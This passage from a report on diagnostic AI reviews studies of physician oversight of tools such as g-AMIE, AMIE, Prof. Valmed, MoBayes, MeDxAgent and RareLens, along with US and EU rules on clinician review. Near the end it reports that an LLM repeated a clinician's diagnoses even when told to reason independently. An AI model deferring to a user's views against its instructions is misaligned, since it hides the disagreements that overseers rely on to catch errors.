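2. Another agent drafts a medical note with four parts: what the patient reported, the measurable findings, the differential with its justification, and the plan. It also drafts a message to the patient.
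3. A physician opens a review screen that shows the chat transcript, the note and the message side by side. The physician can edit the note and the message.
4. The physician either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

No doctor has to watch the chat, so the review can happen whenever a physician is free.

The study used 60 scenarios with actors as patients. Each scenario ran three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human clinicians had to withhold advice and write the same kind of note. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed and edited the drafts without knowing their source, and independent physicians rated the notes before and after the edits.

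| | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewer approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80% | 93.3% |
| Edits improved the differential | 6.7% | 20% | 16.7% |

g-AMIE's full differential included the correct diagnosis in 91.7% of scenarios. The comparison is hard on the human clinicians, who had no training in this workflow and were used to giving advice as they went along.

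Reviewing g-AMIE's work took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation in an earlier AMIE study. The saving is approximate because the two figures come from different studies. Reviewers spent slightly longer on g-AMIE's drafts than on human-written ones, probably because g-AMIE wrote longer notes. Stutz and Harris (2025) report in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* that the reviewers found the work mentally demanding.

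### What the reviewers' edits changed

The independent raters judged g-AMIE's differential better after the edits in 4 of 60 scenarios, worse in 13 (21.7%) and no different in 43, so the edits failed to improve it in 93.3% of scenarios. If edits that changed the rating were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would occur about 5% of the time. The evidence of harm is therefore borderline, but there is much stronger evidence that the edits rarely helped.

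One explanation is that the reviewers had little to fix. g-AMIE ranked a wrong diagnosis first in only 11 scenarios and left the correct one off its list in only 5. Ratings also vary by chance, so a draft that scored unusually well at first will tend to score lower later, even if the edits made no difference. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that this effect, regression towards the mean, may account for some of the decline. It would also help explain why the same reviewers improved the weaker human drafts more often.

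But the raters judged the reviewer's final decision appropriate in only half of the g-AMIE scenarios, and in 43.3% they thought the reviewer had not edited the patient message appropriately. Either the reviewers left real problems in place or the two groups of physicians disagreed about what a good message contains. Some reviewers edited with billing or the next clinician in mind, which the raters may not have considered.

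The ratings may also have fallen because the reviewers removed useful reasoning. They often shortened g-AMIE's notes by deleting the justification for the differential. Their edits also tended to worsen its choice of tests, although they improved its follow-up recommendations. The study does not establish that the deletions lowered the ratings.

The results for the differential fit a third reading, that review adds little once the draft is good. But the reviewers also corrected invented or misreported details and added advice to seek more urgent care, and a rating of the differential may not capture those changes. In one scenario, g-AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A reviewer can catch this kind of error by comparing the note with the transcript.

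The benefit was probably missing mostly because there were few errors to fix, but the study cannot separate the causes of the decline. Asking raters to score the same unedited notes twice would show how much of the decline was due to chance.

The scenarios may also have made review look less useful than it would be in a clinic. The researchers chose 30 conditions that physician assistants are expected to handle under British guidance and 30 that they are not. They also sorted the candidate conditions by whether physicians or AMIE had diagnosed them correctly in the earlier study. If this favoured conditions that AMIE had already got right, the reviewers had fewer errors to find. The reviewers had no training in the task and could not question the patient themselves. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

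### AMIE in an urgent-care clinic

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE with real patients at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. One hundred adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment, which 98 of them attended. This version of AMIE could discuss possible diagnoses with the patient. The clinician received a summary and the transcript, which contained those diagnoses, but did not have to approve either. The clinician then saw the patient and made an independent decision.

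A physician watched every chat live through a shared screen and had instructions to stop it for any of four reasons:

- an immediate risk that the patient would harm themselves or someone else
- serious distress caused by the chat
- a potential for clinical harm
- a request from the patient to stop

The supervisors stopped none of the 100 chats, though with a sample this size, the true rate of stops could be as high as about 3%. They spoke to patients about a problem three times. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's description of a past operation as upcoming.

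The supervisors' job did not include checking whether AMIE's differential was correct or complete. A dangerous omission could have counted as potential clinical harm, but only if the supervisor thought of the missing disease during the chat. AMIE's list left out the final diagnosis in 10 of the 98 cases, and the supervisors stopped none of those conversations. The absence of stops is therefore evidence that the conversations were safe to hold, but it is little evidence that the diagnoses were right.

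AMIE ranked the final diagnosis first in 56% of cases, in its first three in 75%, and in its first seven in 90%. Three internists established the final diagnosis from the patient's record eight weeks after the visit. In 52 of the 98 cases, no diagnostic test had confirmed it, so it often depended on the judgement of a clinician who may have read AMIE's list. If the list influenced that clinician, AMIE would look more accurate than it was. Accuracy was somewhat higher in the 52 unconfirmed cases, but it was also high in the 46 that a test had confirmed.

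In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned (27%), clinicians reported having no chance to review AMIE's transcript or summary before the appointment. A hospital cannot count on clinician review as a second check if it is missed this often.

Blinded raters found the differentials of AMIE and the clinicians about equally good, but rated the clinicians' management plans as more practical and more cost-effective. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) acknowledge in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* that the study cannot show how effective AMIE is compared with the clinic's usual workflow, because it had no control group. The study also excluded anyone triage staff had judged to need emergency care, which would rule out the patient with tearing chest pain.

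### A certified product that saved time

Prof. Valmed, an LLM-based diagnostic tool, received the European Union's CE mark in March 2025, which allows its sale for medical use. The ALLIANCE trial, reported in a 2026 preprint by Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues, tested whether the tool helps physicians diagnose rheumatic diseases. Philipps University Marburg registered the trial as *Evaluation of a Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model as a Diagnostic Copilot*, with better diagnosis as the aim, but the trial found a benefit only in speed.

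According to RheumNow's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), 82 physicians in Germany and Norway each diagnosed three written cases. Half had access to Prof. Valmed and half used their normal resources. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports how accurate the physicians were before they used either.

| | Prof. Valmed | Normal resources |
|---|---|---|
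| Top diagnosis correct, before help | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Top diagnosis correct, with help | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Correct diagnosis among three, with help | 49.2% | 39.2% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

Only the difference in time was statistically significant. Prof. Valmed alone listed the correct diagnosis first in 33.3% of cases and among its first three in 47.6%, almost exactly the same as the physicians who used it. The researchers also found signs of substantial over-reliance. With the tool, physicians' average confidence rose from 39% to 57%, while their accuracy rose from 22% to 33%. Some of the time they saved may have come from checking less.

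The trial used three written cases rather than patients in a clinic. The cases were uncommon diseases from published reports, and only about a quarter of the participants were rheumatology specialists. The results might differ for common complaints or for specialists who know what the tool should have considered.

None of these three studies can show whether a physician's review improves patients' health, because one used actors, one had no comparison group and one used written cases. To test this in a field trial, researchers would have to assign real patients to AI drafts with or without a given form of review, then track their outcomes.

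### What US law requires

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act exempted some diagnostic decision support software, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. Three of the four conditions for exemption are that the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must support the decisions of a health professional.

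Under the fourth condition, the software must be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when diagnosing or treating a patient (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026).

This condition applies to the software and does not require doctors to carry out a review, so a developer can meet it by making review possible, even if busy doctors rarely do it. The exemption covers only advice to professionals, so a system that interviews patients, as g-AMIE does, would probably not qualify as a whole.

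The FDA issued its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, on 29 January 2026. It replaced a version from 6 January, which had replaced one from 2022. The law firm Frier Levitt lists what the FDA recommends that developers disclose: the software's intended use, the patients it is meant for, the inputs it needs, and a plain-language account of how they developed and validated the algorithm. According to an article in the National Law Review, the software should also give the professional relevant information about the patient, including what is unknown.

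Two changes in the 2026 guidance affect how much a reviewer can check. The FDA now more openly permits software that offers a single recommendation, according to the consultancy Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*. If a tool displays only "heart attack", the doctor must think of dissection unprompted. The FDA will also consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when it judges whether independent review is possible, according to another National Law Review article. A tool for emergency chest pain could therefore fail the fourth condition even if it displays all its reasons, because the doctor may have no time to weigh them.

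The rules for generative AI may change again. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use it (FDA, 2026). *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) describes the FDA's proposal to assess a device's risk by how independently it acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency received hundreds of comments. A sign-off step would presumably make a device count as less independent. But if reviewers approve nearly every draft, the device may in practice be making most of the decisions.

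### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act addresses oversight more directly. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to this task must be able to:

- understand the system's capabilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
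- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system safely

Awareness of automation bias is a modest standard, since Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how often reviewers accept wrong outputs or to show that the warnings work. Article 14 generally requires two competent people to separately verify a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, but has no such rule for a diagnosis.

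Hospitals have a separate duty under Article 26 to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026, *The EU AI Act*). For a differential, that competence has to include the ability to think of diseases missing from the list. In an EU study cited in the same paper, only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act's obligations.

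These duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. An amending regulation delayed them in July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Under the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products already covered by their own safety legislation. The law firm Freshfields confirms that these products include medical devices.

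The duties could also change before that date. DLA Piper notes that the European Commission can limit the Act's requirements for sectors such as medical devices, as long as the overall level of protection does not fall. A separate proposal would make device law the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). The European Parliament aims to vote on its position on that proposal in early 2027, the Council of the EU (2026) reports.

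### Whether a stated basis can reveal an omission

The stated basis for a list of diagnoses usually gives reasons only for the diagnoses on it, so a doctor can find every reason correct and still not think of dissection. But the basis can give indirect clues to a missing diagnosis. If the software shows which diagnosis explains each finding, the doctor may notice that none explains the weak pulse. If it lists the diseases it considered and rejected, the doctor can see whether dissection was among them. If it shows that nobody has compared the pulses in both arms, the doctor knows what to examine next. The FDA's recommendation to display unknowns could help in this last way, but the display would point to a missing finding rather than a missing disease, and the doctor must still see why the pulses matter.

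In the g-AMIE study, a reviewer could find the overlooked abdominal pain because it was in the transcript. But g-AMIE asked about only 64% of the warning signs that the scenario writers had listed. The human groups asked about fewer, 40% and 52%, and a good clinician would not be expected to ask about all of them. When nobody asks a question, the transcript contains no answer to compare with the note, so the reviewer has to realise that someone should have asked it.

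Reviewers often deleted the justification for the differential to save space, even though it is the part of g-AMIE's note that best explains its ranking of diagnoses. This also reduces the value of a stated basis, because a later clinician who received the shortened note would have less to check.

### Who is responsible for a missed diagnosis

The FDA exemption and Article 14 regulate how companies design and sell software. They do not determine who must compensate a patient whose dissection both the tool and the doctor missed. In a US malpractice case, the court usually asks whether the doctor acted as a reasonably careful doctor would have in the same situation. A signature identifies the doctor who approved the draft, but it does not prove that a careful doctor would have caught the omission.

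g-AMIE is designed to leave accountability with the reviewing physician. But Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The AMA, the largest US physicians' association, has called for oversight proportionate to risk.

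The providers' argument is strong for errors that only show up across many patients. A doctor who sees one list at a time cannot know that a tool omits dissection for, say, 30% of the patients who have it, but the developer can measure this before selling the product. The argument is weaker when the doctor had information that the tool lacked. If the doctor felt the weak pulse and did not enter it, the developer could not have prevented the omission. Many cases would involve both failures, so a rule that holds only one party responsible would give the other less reason to prevent its share of the errors.

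### Whether review still helps when the AI is stronger

A reviewer improves the final answers only by correcting more of the AI's wrong answers than they spoil of its right ones. If the AI is right in a share p of cases, and the reviewer corrects a share c of its errors and spoils a share h of its correct answers, then

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × c − p × h

The dermatology study in the previous section provides realistic values for c and h. When CORA was wrong, the physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of 92 decisions, so c was 34%. When CORA was right, they ended with a wrong answer in 67 of 644, so h was 10%. The table applies these rates to AI systems of different accuracy.

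| AI accuracy without review | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Correct answers spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 135 | 62 | +72 |
| 75% | 84 | 78 | +6 |
| 87.5% (CORA) | 42 | 91 | −49 |
| 95% | 17 | 99 | −82 |

At these rates, review raises accuracy if the AI is right less than about 76% of the time and lowers it if the AI is right more often than that. The rates would not stay fixed in practice. Physicians might overrule a better system less often, which would lower h, but its remaining errors might be harder to spot, which would lower c. Unlike the CORA physicians, a doctor who signs off on a draft starts from the AI's version.

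The case against routine human correction rests mainly on this arithmetic. The results from MAI-DxO and the Boston emergency department support its premise that AI can be the better diagnostician. The g-AMIE edits also support the case, since they did more harm than good to the stronger drafts and more often improved the weaker ones.

However, *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which medical students with an LLM diagnosed more accurately than both students without one and the LLM alone. They took 505 seconds per case, compared with 287 for students without the LLM. In ALLIANCE, physicians with an AI tool worked faster than those without it but did no better than the tool alone. People may improve more on an AI's answer when they spend time working through it, but the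 two trials cannot establish this because they used different participants and software.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* argues that doctors will remain essential because AI is reliable only on common, well-represented presentations. That claim is too strong for the best current systems, given MAI-DxO's results on difficult cases. The article also argues, independently of that claim, that if AI handles the routine cases, doctors will get less practice and may lose the skills they need for the hard ones. If that happened, c in the formula would fall, and a hospital that kept the sign-off step would get less protection from it each year.

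Average accuracy also does not measure how serious errors are. A reviewer who wrongly changes five correct diagnoses of muscle strain but catches one dissection the tool missed lowers overall accuracy but may save a life. This is a reason for reviewers to intervene mainly when a dangerous disease is possible, although no one has shown that they can reliably do this.

The reviewer's access to information probably matters as much as their skill. The g-AMIE reviewers read the text the AI had produced and could not examine anyone. The Boston clinicians met their patients and could consult their records, which AMIE could not. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam suggest that this helped the clinicians write more practical plans. A doctor who reasons less well than the AI from a written history can still correct it by finding a weak pulse that nobody had recorded. The case for human review is therefore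 stronger when the reviewer can gather new findings than when they only reread the AI's draft.

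## Methods for reducing the bias and the checking work

Developers can try to make the list of possible diagnoses less biased or make its faults easier for a doctor to find. Most methods do some of both, but they tend to move the checking to another person or stage rather than remove it.

### Explicit probabilities

MoBayes, a system by Kesmen and colleagues, uses an LLM only to handle language. A table stores how common each disease is and how probable each finding is in each disease. The LLM codes the patient's opening description as findings. A Bayesian module then chooses the next question, the LLM puts it into words and codes the reply, and the module updates the probability of every disease. The system names a disease once its probability passes a set threshold. If no disease passes the threshold before the questions run out, the system gives no diagnosis.

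Patients often hedge, so each coded reply gets a weight c, from 1 for a clear answer down to 0.05. The module uses this weight to soften the evidence:

adjusted P(x | d) = c × P(x | d) + (1 − c)

In the chest pain case, 40% of patients with dissection and 2% of the others report tearing pain. The table shows a single update from the starting probability of 0.1%.

| Reply about tearing pain | c | Adjusted, dissection | Adjusted, others | Likelihood ratio | New probability of dissection |
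|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, definitely" | 1 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 20 | 2% |
| A yes that needs interpretation | 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.216 | 2.4 | 0.24% |
| "I think so" | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 1.4 | 0.14% |

Some caution about vague answers is sensible, but this rule most heavily discounts findings that are uncommon in people without the disease, which are often the best evidence for a rare disease. When a patient describes the pain vaguely, the estimated probabilities therefore stay close to the starting prevalence, which favours heart attack.

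The choice of questions has a similar weakness. The module picks the question with the largest expected reduction in overall uncertainty, measured in bits. A question that perfectly separates two equally likely diseases reduces uncertainty by one bit. When dissection has a probability of 0.1%, asking about tearing pain reduces the uncertainty about dissection by only about 0.001 bits. The measure doesn't account for how dangerous a disease is, so the module may ask about dissection late or never.

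Kesmen and colleagues tested MoBayes on DDxPlus, a collection of computer-generated patients covering 49 diseases. They sorted the diseases into thirds by prevalence and compared the full GPT-5.4 on its own to MoBayes, which used the small GPT-5.4-nano to process language. In a separate experiment, they replaced the true prevalences with a flat prior, which gives every disease the same starting probability. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of patients.

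| Correct first diagnosis | GPT-5.4 alone | MoBayes, main test | MoBayes, second test, true prevalence | MoBayes, second test, flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common diseases (20 patients) | 11 | 18 | 14 | 14 |
| Medium (17) | 12 | 12 | 13 | 11 |
| Rare (13) | 7 | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| All (50) | 30 | 39 | 35 | 35 |

Seven of the nine extra correct diagnoses in the main test were of common diseases. The researchers attribute GPT-5.4's weakness on rare diseases to how often diseases appear in its training text, but GPT-5.4 was right about equally often on common diseases (55%) and rare ones (54%). These results are therefore poor evidence that MoBayes corrects a common-condition bias.

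The flat prior, which corresponds to a = 0 in the earlier formula, got two more rare cases right and two fewer medium ones. It would do worse in a clinic, because the test overrepresented rare diseases. The test had 13 patients with rare diseases and 20 with common ones, whereas the most common disease in DDxPlus is about 200 times as frequent as the rarest. The tests are also too small to settle much. MoBayes with true prevalences got 18 common cases right in one test and 14 in the other, apparently with the same settings.

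DDxPlus also suits MoBayes unusually well. The researchers filled its table from about a million training records from the same synthetic source, so it had nearly exact statistics for the patients it was tested on. On 100 cases based on US licensing exam questions, where an LLM had to write the table, MoBayes was right in 70%. The same small LLM alone, with a step-by-step prompt, scored 71%, and the best competing system scored 80%.

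A third comparison is more informative about bias. GPT-5.4 wrote the table for 18 diseases and separately supplied the probabilities for generating the test patients. MoBayes was right in 70% of 50 cases and GPT-5.4 alone in 72%. On a score that combines accuracy with how often the system answers, GPT-5.4 fell from 95 on common diseases to 75 on rare ones, while MoBayes scored 83 on common diseases and 84 on rare ones. GPT-5.4 could apparently supply information about the rare diseases but used it less well in conversation. With Gemini 3.1, MoBayes's advantage on rare diseases was only three points. Both tests drew each patient's findings independently of one another, as the Bayesian module assumes, but real findings are rarely independent.

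MoBayes makes some checking easier because a doctor can read the coded findings, see how much each one moved the odds and correct any that are wrong. Coding errors were common. Across six versions of the system, 41 of 83 wrong diagnoses came from sessions in which the software had recorded at least three findings that were not in the patient's profile, although the simulated patient caused some of these by answering inaccurately. But the system ignores anything a patient volunteers outside the question asked. If the patient mentions tearing pain while answering a question about smoking, the doctor has to notice that it is missing from the coded findings.

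Someone must also check the table. With 49 diseases and 314 findings, it holds more than 15,000 sets of probabilities. An expert can review them once for all patients instead of at every visit, but this is a large task. A table may also work less well on patients from a different source. When MoBayes used GPT-5.4's table on patients generated from Gemini's table, its accuracy fell from 70% to 52%, partly because only 43% of those patients' findings matched entries in GPT-5.4's table.

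The threshold can reduce a doctor's workload further. With Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite handling the language, MoBayes was right in 74% of the 50 DDxPlus cases when it always answered. With a threshold of 95%, it answered in 29 cases and was right in 28, leaving 21 for a doctor. But every patient in that test had a disease in the table. If a patient has dissection but the table doesn't include it, the module divides all the probability among the listed diseases, and one of them may still pass the threshold.

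### Several agents and several models

MeDxAgent, like Microsoft's MAI-DxO, divides the diagnostic work among several prompts to an LLM. Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues (2026), in *MeDxAgent*, tested it on 4,421 written cases, with an LLM playing the patient. Their baseline was an LLM that asked up to 20 questions and named three candidate diagnoses after each reply. MeDxAgent adds four components:

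- A summariser turns the conversation into a clinical summary.
- Nine specialists and a generalist, all played by the LLM, each propose three diagnoses.
- A knowledge graph, a database of links between diseases and symptoms, supplies three more.
- An "evidence gap" agent lists the missing information that would best support or rule out the candidates.

A selector reduces these candidates to a final three. With GPT-4o, now an old model, MeDxAgent raised average accuracy from 47.1% to 57.4%. GPT-4o reached 66.8% when given the whole case at once.

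| Prevalence of the disease | Baseline | MeDxAgent | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common (over 1 in 100) | 56.3% | 61.1% | 4.8 | 11% |
| Uncommon | 55.4% | 64.5% | 9.1 | 20% |
| Rare (under 1 in 2,000) | 37.1% | 49.0% | 11.9 | 19% |

MeDxAgent narrowed the gap between common and rare diseases from about 19 points to 12. The gain was larger on rare diseases partly because there were more errors to fix, since MeDxAgent removed about the same share of errors for rare diseases as for uncommon ones.

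Better questioning accounts for 5.0 of the 11.9 points gained on rare diseases. The LLM had to ask for the patient's age and sex first, was told how many questions remained, and from the tenth turn chose questions to distinguish between its current candidate diagnoses. The summariser added 3.6 points, and the other three agents together added 3.3. Asking for age first helped especially with children, because the baseline had defaulted to adult presentations of diseases in 39 paediatric cases.

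Average accuracy was 52.8% when the targeted questions began at turn 10, but 34.7% when they began at turn 2, well below the baseline. An LLM that tries to distinguish between three weak early guesses spends its questions on the wrong diseases, a form of anchoring. The specialists, the knowledge graph and the evidence gap agent each lowered accuracy by one to two points when added alone, although removing any of them from the full system also lowered it. Sanghvi and colleagues suggest that each agent supplies something the others need. For example, the evidence gap agent tended to look for support for the leading diagnosis unless other agents had supplied alternatives.

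The benefit was smaller with other models. Average accuracy rose by about two points with Grok 4.1 and three with DeepSeek-V3.2, but on published case reports both models scored more than five points below their own baselines. Emergency medicine was the only specialty in which MeDxAgent with GPT-4o did not beat the baseline, so MeDxAgent may not help much with the chest pain patient.

MeDxAgent's most useful output for a doctor may be the list of evidence gaps, because it helps the doctor decide what to examine or ask next. An entry such as "pulses in both arms not compared" would directly address the cause of the omission in the chest pain case. However, the final list has only three diagnoses, and the correct one was missing in 32% of cases. It may have been among the 33 candidates before the selector dropped it, so showing the rejected candidates would let a reviewer catch some omissions,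 but the reviewer would have a longer list to read.

Other developers combine different models instead of several copies of one. RareLens (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collects answers from a panel of LLMs and uses another trained program to weigh them. Using only information from a first visit, it ranked the correct rare disease first in 65.5% of 8,567 cases and in the top five in 79.6%. GPT-5, the best single model tested, scored 57.1% and 72.3%. RareLens also beat simple voting and averaging, so some of the gain came from learning which models to rely on for which cases. A full run, including treatment and prognosis, took about 11 minutes and cost 46 cents in model calls. The ranked list given to the doctor can still omit the correct disease.

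### Retrieval from curated disease profiles

Retrieval gives an LLM access to disease profiles that people have compiled, so its information about a rare disease is not limited to what was in its training text. MeDxAgent's knowledge graph is a simple example. At each turn, the software looks up the symptoms reported so far, counts how many match each disease, and gives the LLM the three diseases with the most matches.

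Adding the graph alone lowered average accuracy from 52.8% to 51.7%, because the selector gave the graph's suggestions too much weight. The graph helped slightly in the complete system, where removing it lowered accuracy from 57.4% to 56.0%. The scoring method probably limits the benefit, since a disease that matches three vague symptoms outranks one that matches two decisive ones. The graph also contains no test results. Results from Jiang and colleagues on very rare diseases suggest that a phenotype ranker that gives more weight to distinctive findings should supply better candidates.

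More elaborate systems, such as DeepRare, also search published literature and cite what they find. DeepRare's accuracy varied so much across the collections Nguyen and colleagues compared that a hospital could not predict the system's benefit from one published score.

A link to a disease profile lets a doctor quickly confirm that a weak pulse in one arm is a recognised sign of dissection, but it cannot show what this patient has. Retrieval helps with omissions only if the software searches the whole catalogue and shows enough of the results. The doctor then only has to check that the findings were coded correctly and that the catalogue contains the disease.

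### A separate list of dangerous diagnoses

Ranking diagnoses by probability can give the opposite order from ranking them by harm, as an earlier example showed. A tool could therefore show one list of likely causes, ranked by probability, and another of must-not-miss diagnoses, each with the finding or test that would rule it out.

| Likely causes | Must-not-miss diagnoses | What would help rule it out |
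|---|---|---|
| Muscle strain | Heart attack | Repeated heart tracings and blood tests |
| Acid reflux | Aortic dissection | CT scan of the aorta |
| Heart attack | Clot in the lung | Blood test or CT scan, depending on the risk |

MeDxAgent prompts its cardiology specialist to consider emergencies, including aortic dissection, but does not list them separately. The specialist can return only its three most likely diagnoses, and the selector then chooses three from all the candidates, so an improbable emergency can be dropped at either stage. A separate list would keep it in the results.

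Doctors could write the second list, of diseases to rule out, in advance for each common complaint. A hospital would then check each list once, and the list would not have the LLM's blind spots. The doctor at the bedside would rule out a few named diseases instead of searching for anything the LLM had left out.

A fixed list works only if the complaint triggers it, so a chest pain list doesn't help dissection patients who have no pain. An LLM could extend the list to fit unusual patients, but the doctor would then have to check for omissions again. Each extra entry may also lead doctors to order another test, and false alarms accumulate quickly, as in the earlier example of ten improbable diseases. A trial of the benefit would have to count both the additional dangerous diseases doctors caught by using two lists instead of one and the scans they ordered to catch them.

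### Signals about when to look harder

A doctor who cannot check every list thoroughly could concentrate on the doubtful ones if the software could identify them. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 randomised trial, tested a way to flag them. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating averaged scores from three LLMs from different families.

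Physicians given the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier Lahore trial, similar errors lowered scores by 14 points. The signals may therefore have recovered about half of the loss, although the two trials used different models and participants.

The trial's registered question was whether the signals reduce acceptance of incorrect recommendations. The reported score covers all six cases, so it does not show how much of the gain came from rejecting bad advice and how much from accepting good advice with more confidence. Because the physicians received both signals together, the result also does not show whether the traffic light would work alone.

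The planted errors probably made the traffic light look better than it would be in practice. The researchers put the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, so the three other models were not especially likely to make the same mistakes. Models are more likely to share natural errors, because they often fail on the same cases.

Suppose each of three models misses 40% of a tool's errors. If their misses are independent, all three miss only 0.4³, or 6.4%, of the errors. If they all miss the same errors, they miss 40% together, and the second and third models add nothing. The doctor may then see a list that has passed all three checks but omits the diagnosis, which is worse than having no check if it discourages a second look.

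In RareLens, when different LLMs each listed five diagnoses for the same patient at a first visit, two lists typically had only one or two in common. This small overlap doesn't establish that the models err independently, because two models can list different wrong diseases and both omit the right one. Among the cases that at least ten models got wrong, the trained combination found the correct diagnosis in 15.3%. The models' answers therefore contained some usable information even when nearly every model failed, but most of these cases remained wrong.

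Comparing models that share a bias can therefore reveal it only partly. Disagreement among them is a good reason to look harder, but agreement is weak reassurance, particularly about a rare disease. A different kind of source, such as a phenotype ranker or a fixed list of emergencies, is more likely to expose an omission that the LLMs share.

Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues, in *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, tested another signal in 2026. A small LLM, Qwen2.5-1.5B, reads the case and then measures how predictable the name of a proposed diagnosis is as the next words. For a name made up of N word pieces, the score is

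perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_N) / N)

where each p is the probability the LLM gives to a piece after reading the case and the earlier pieces. If every piece has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. A low score means that the name follows naturally from the text.

The researchers scored ten-item lists that three older LLMs had written for 392 published cases. Correct diagnoses had a median perplexity of 43 and incorrect ones 133. A random correct diagnosis scored better than a random incorrect one about 67% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Within a single list, however, the correct diagnosis had the best score only about a quarter of the time. GPT-4's own order was much better:

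| GPT-4's lists for 392 cases | Correct diagnosis first |
|---|---|
| In GPT-4's original order | 214 (54.6%) |
| Reordered by perplexity | 82 (20.9%) |

Reordering the lists by this score would therefore have discarded most of GPT-4's correct first choices. Hirosawa and colleagues also advise against using the score alone to rank diagnoses.

The perplexity score could even add to the bias toward common conditions, because familiar words are easier to predict whatever the patient has. A statistical model using only features of the wording, such as length, word frequency and overlap with the case, separated correct from incorrect diagnoses almost as well as perplexity did (64% compared with 67%). Perplexity was still informative after the researchers adjusted for these features, but they could not measure how often each term had appeared in the scoring model's training text.

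One proposed remedy is to compare a diagnosis's score with the likelihood the model assigns to the same name when it isn't given the case. This would remove much of the advantage of a familiar name and leave a measure closer to the strength of the evidence. A tool could then add the condition's true prevalence. The comparison would not supply a diagnosis missing from the list, and GPT-4's lists lacked the correct one in 52 of the 392 cases.

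RareLens also includes an alert that a patient may have a rare disease, without naming which one. This addresses omissions more directly because it can prompt a doctor to look beyond a list of common conditions. In testing, the alert fired for 77.8% of patients with a rare disease and did not fire for 93.5% of the rest. 82% of its alerts were correct, but that share would probably be lower in settings where rare diseases are less common than in the full dataset, where 27% of patients had one.

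In a clinic where 5% of patients have one, the results for 1,000 patients would be quite different:

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| 50 patients with a rare disease | 39 | 11 |
| 950 patients without | 62 | 888 |

Only about 39% of the alerts would then be correct. A doctor would investigate about 100 patients further instead of 1,000, which is much less work. But each investigation could involve a specialist or genetic testing, and 11 patients would get no warning.

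### Whether the doctor or the AI goes first

Having the doctor write a differential before seeing the AI's requires no new model, and comparing the two lists can reveal diagnoses that either one missed. Seeing the AI's list first may save the doctor time, but it makes the doctor more likely to start from the AI's errors.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, compared AI-first and clinician-first assessment in a randomised trial of 70 clinicians. In both orders, the clinician and a customised LLM each assessed the case, and the LLM then wrote a synthesis showing where they agreed and disagreed, with comments. Accuracy was 85% when the AI went first, 82% when the clinician did, and 75% for clinicians using their usual resources. A three-point difference in a trial of this size is little reason to prefer either order, but both seem better than working without the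 AI.

The synthesis shortens one part of the review by letting a doctor concentrate on the disagreements, but it is less useful if the AI has copied the doctor. As described earlier, the AI repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses far more often when it went second. The Brighter Side's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* adds that it did so even though the researchers had told it to reason independently. Its recommended next steps also overlapped completely with the clinician's more often when it went second, in 52% of sampled cases compared with 24% when it went first.

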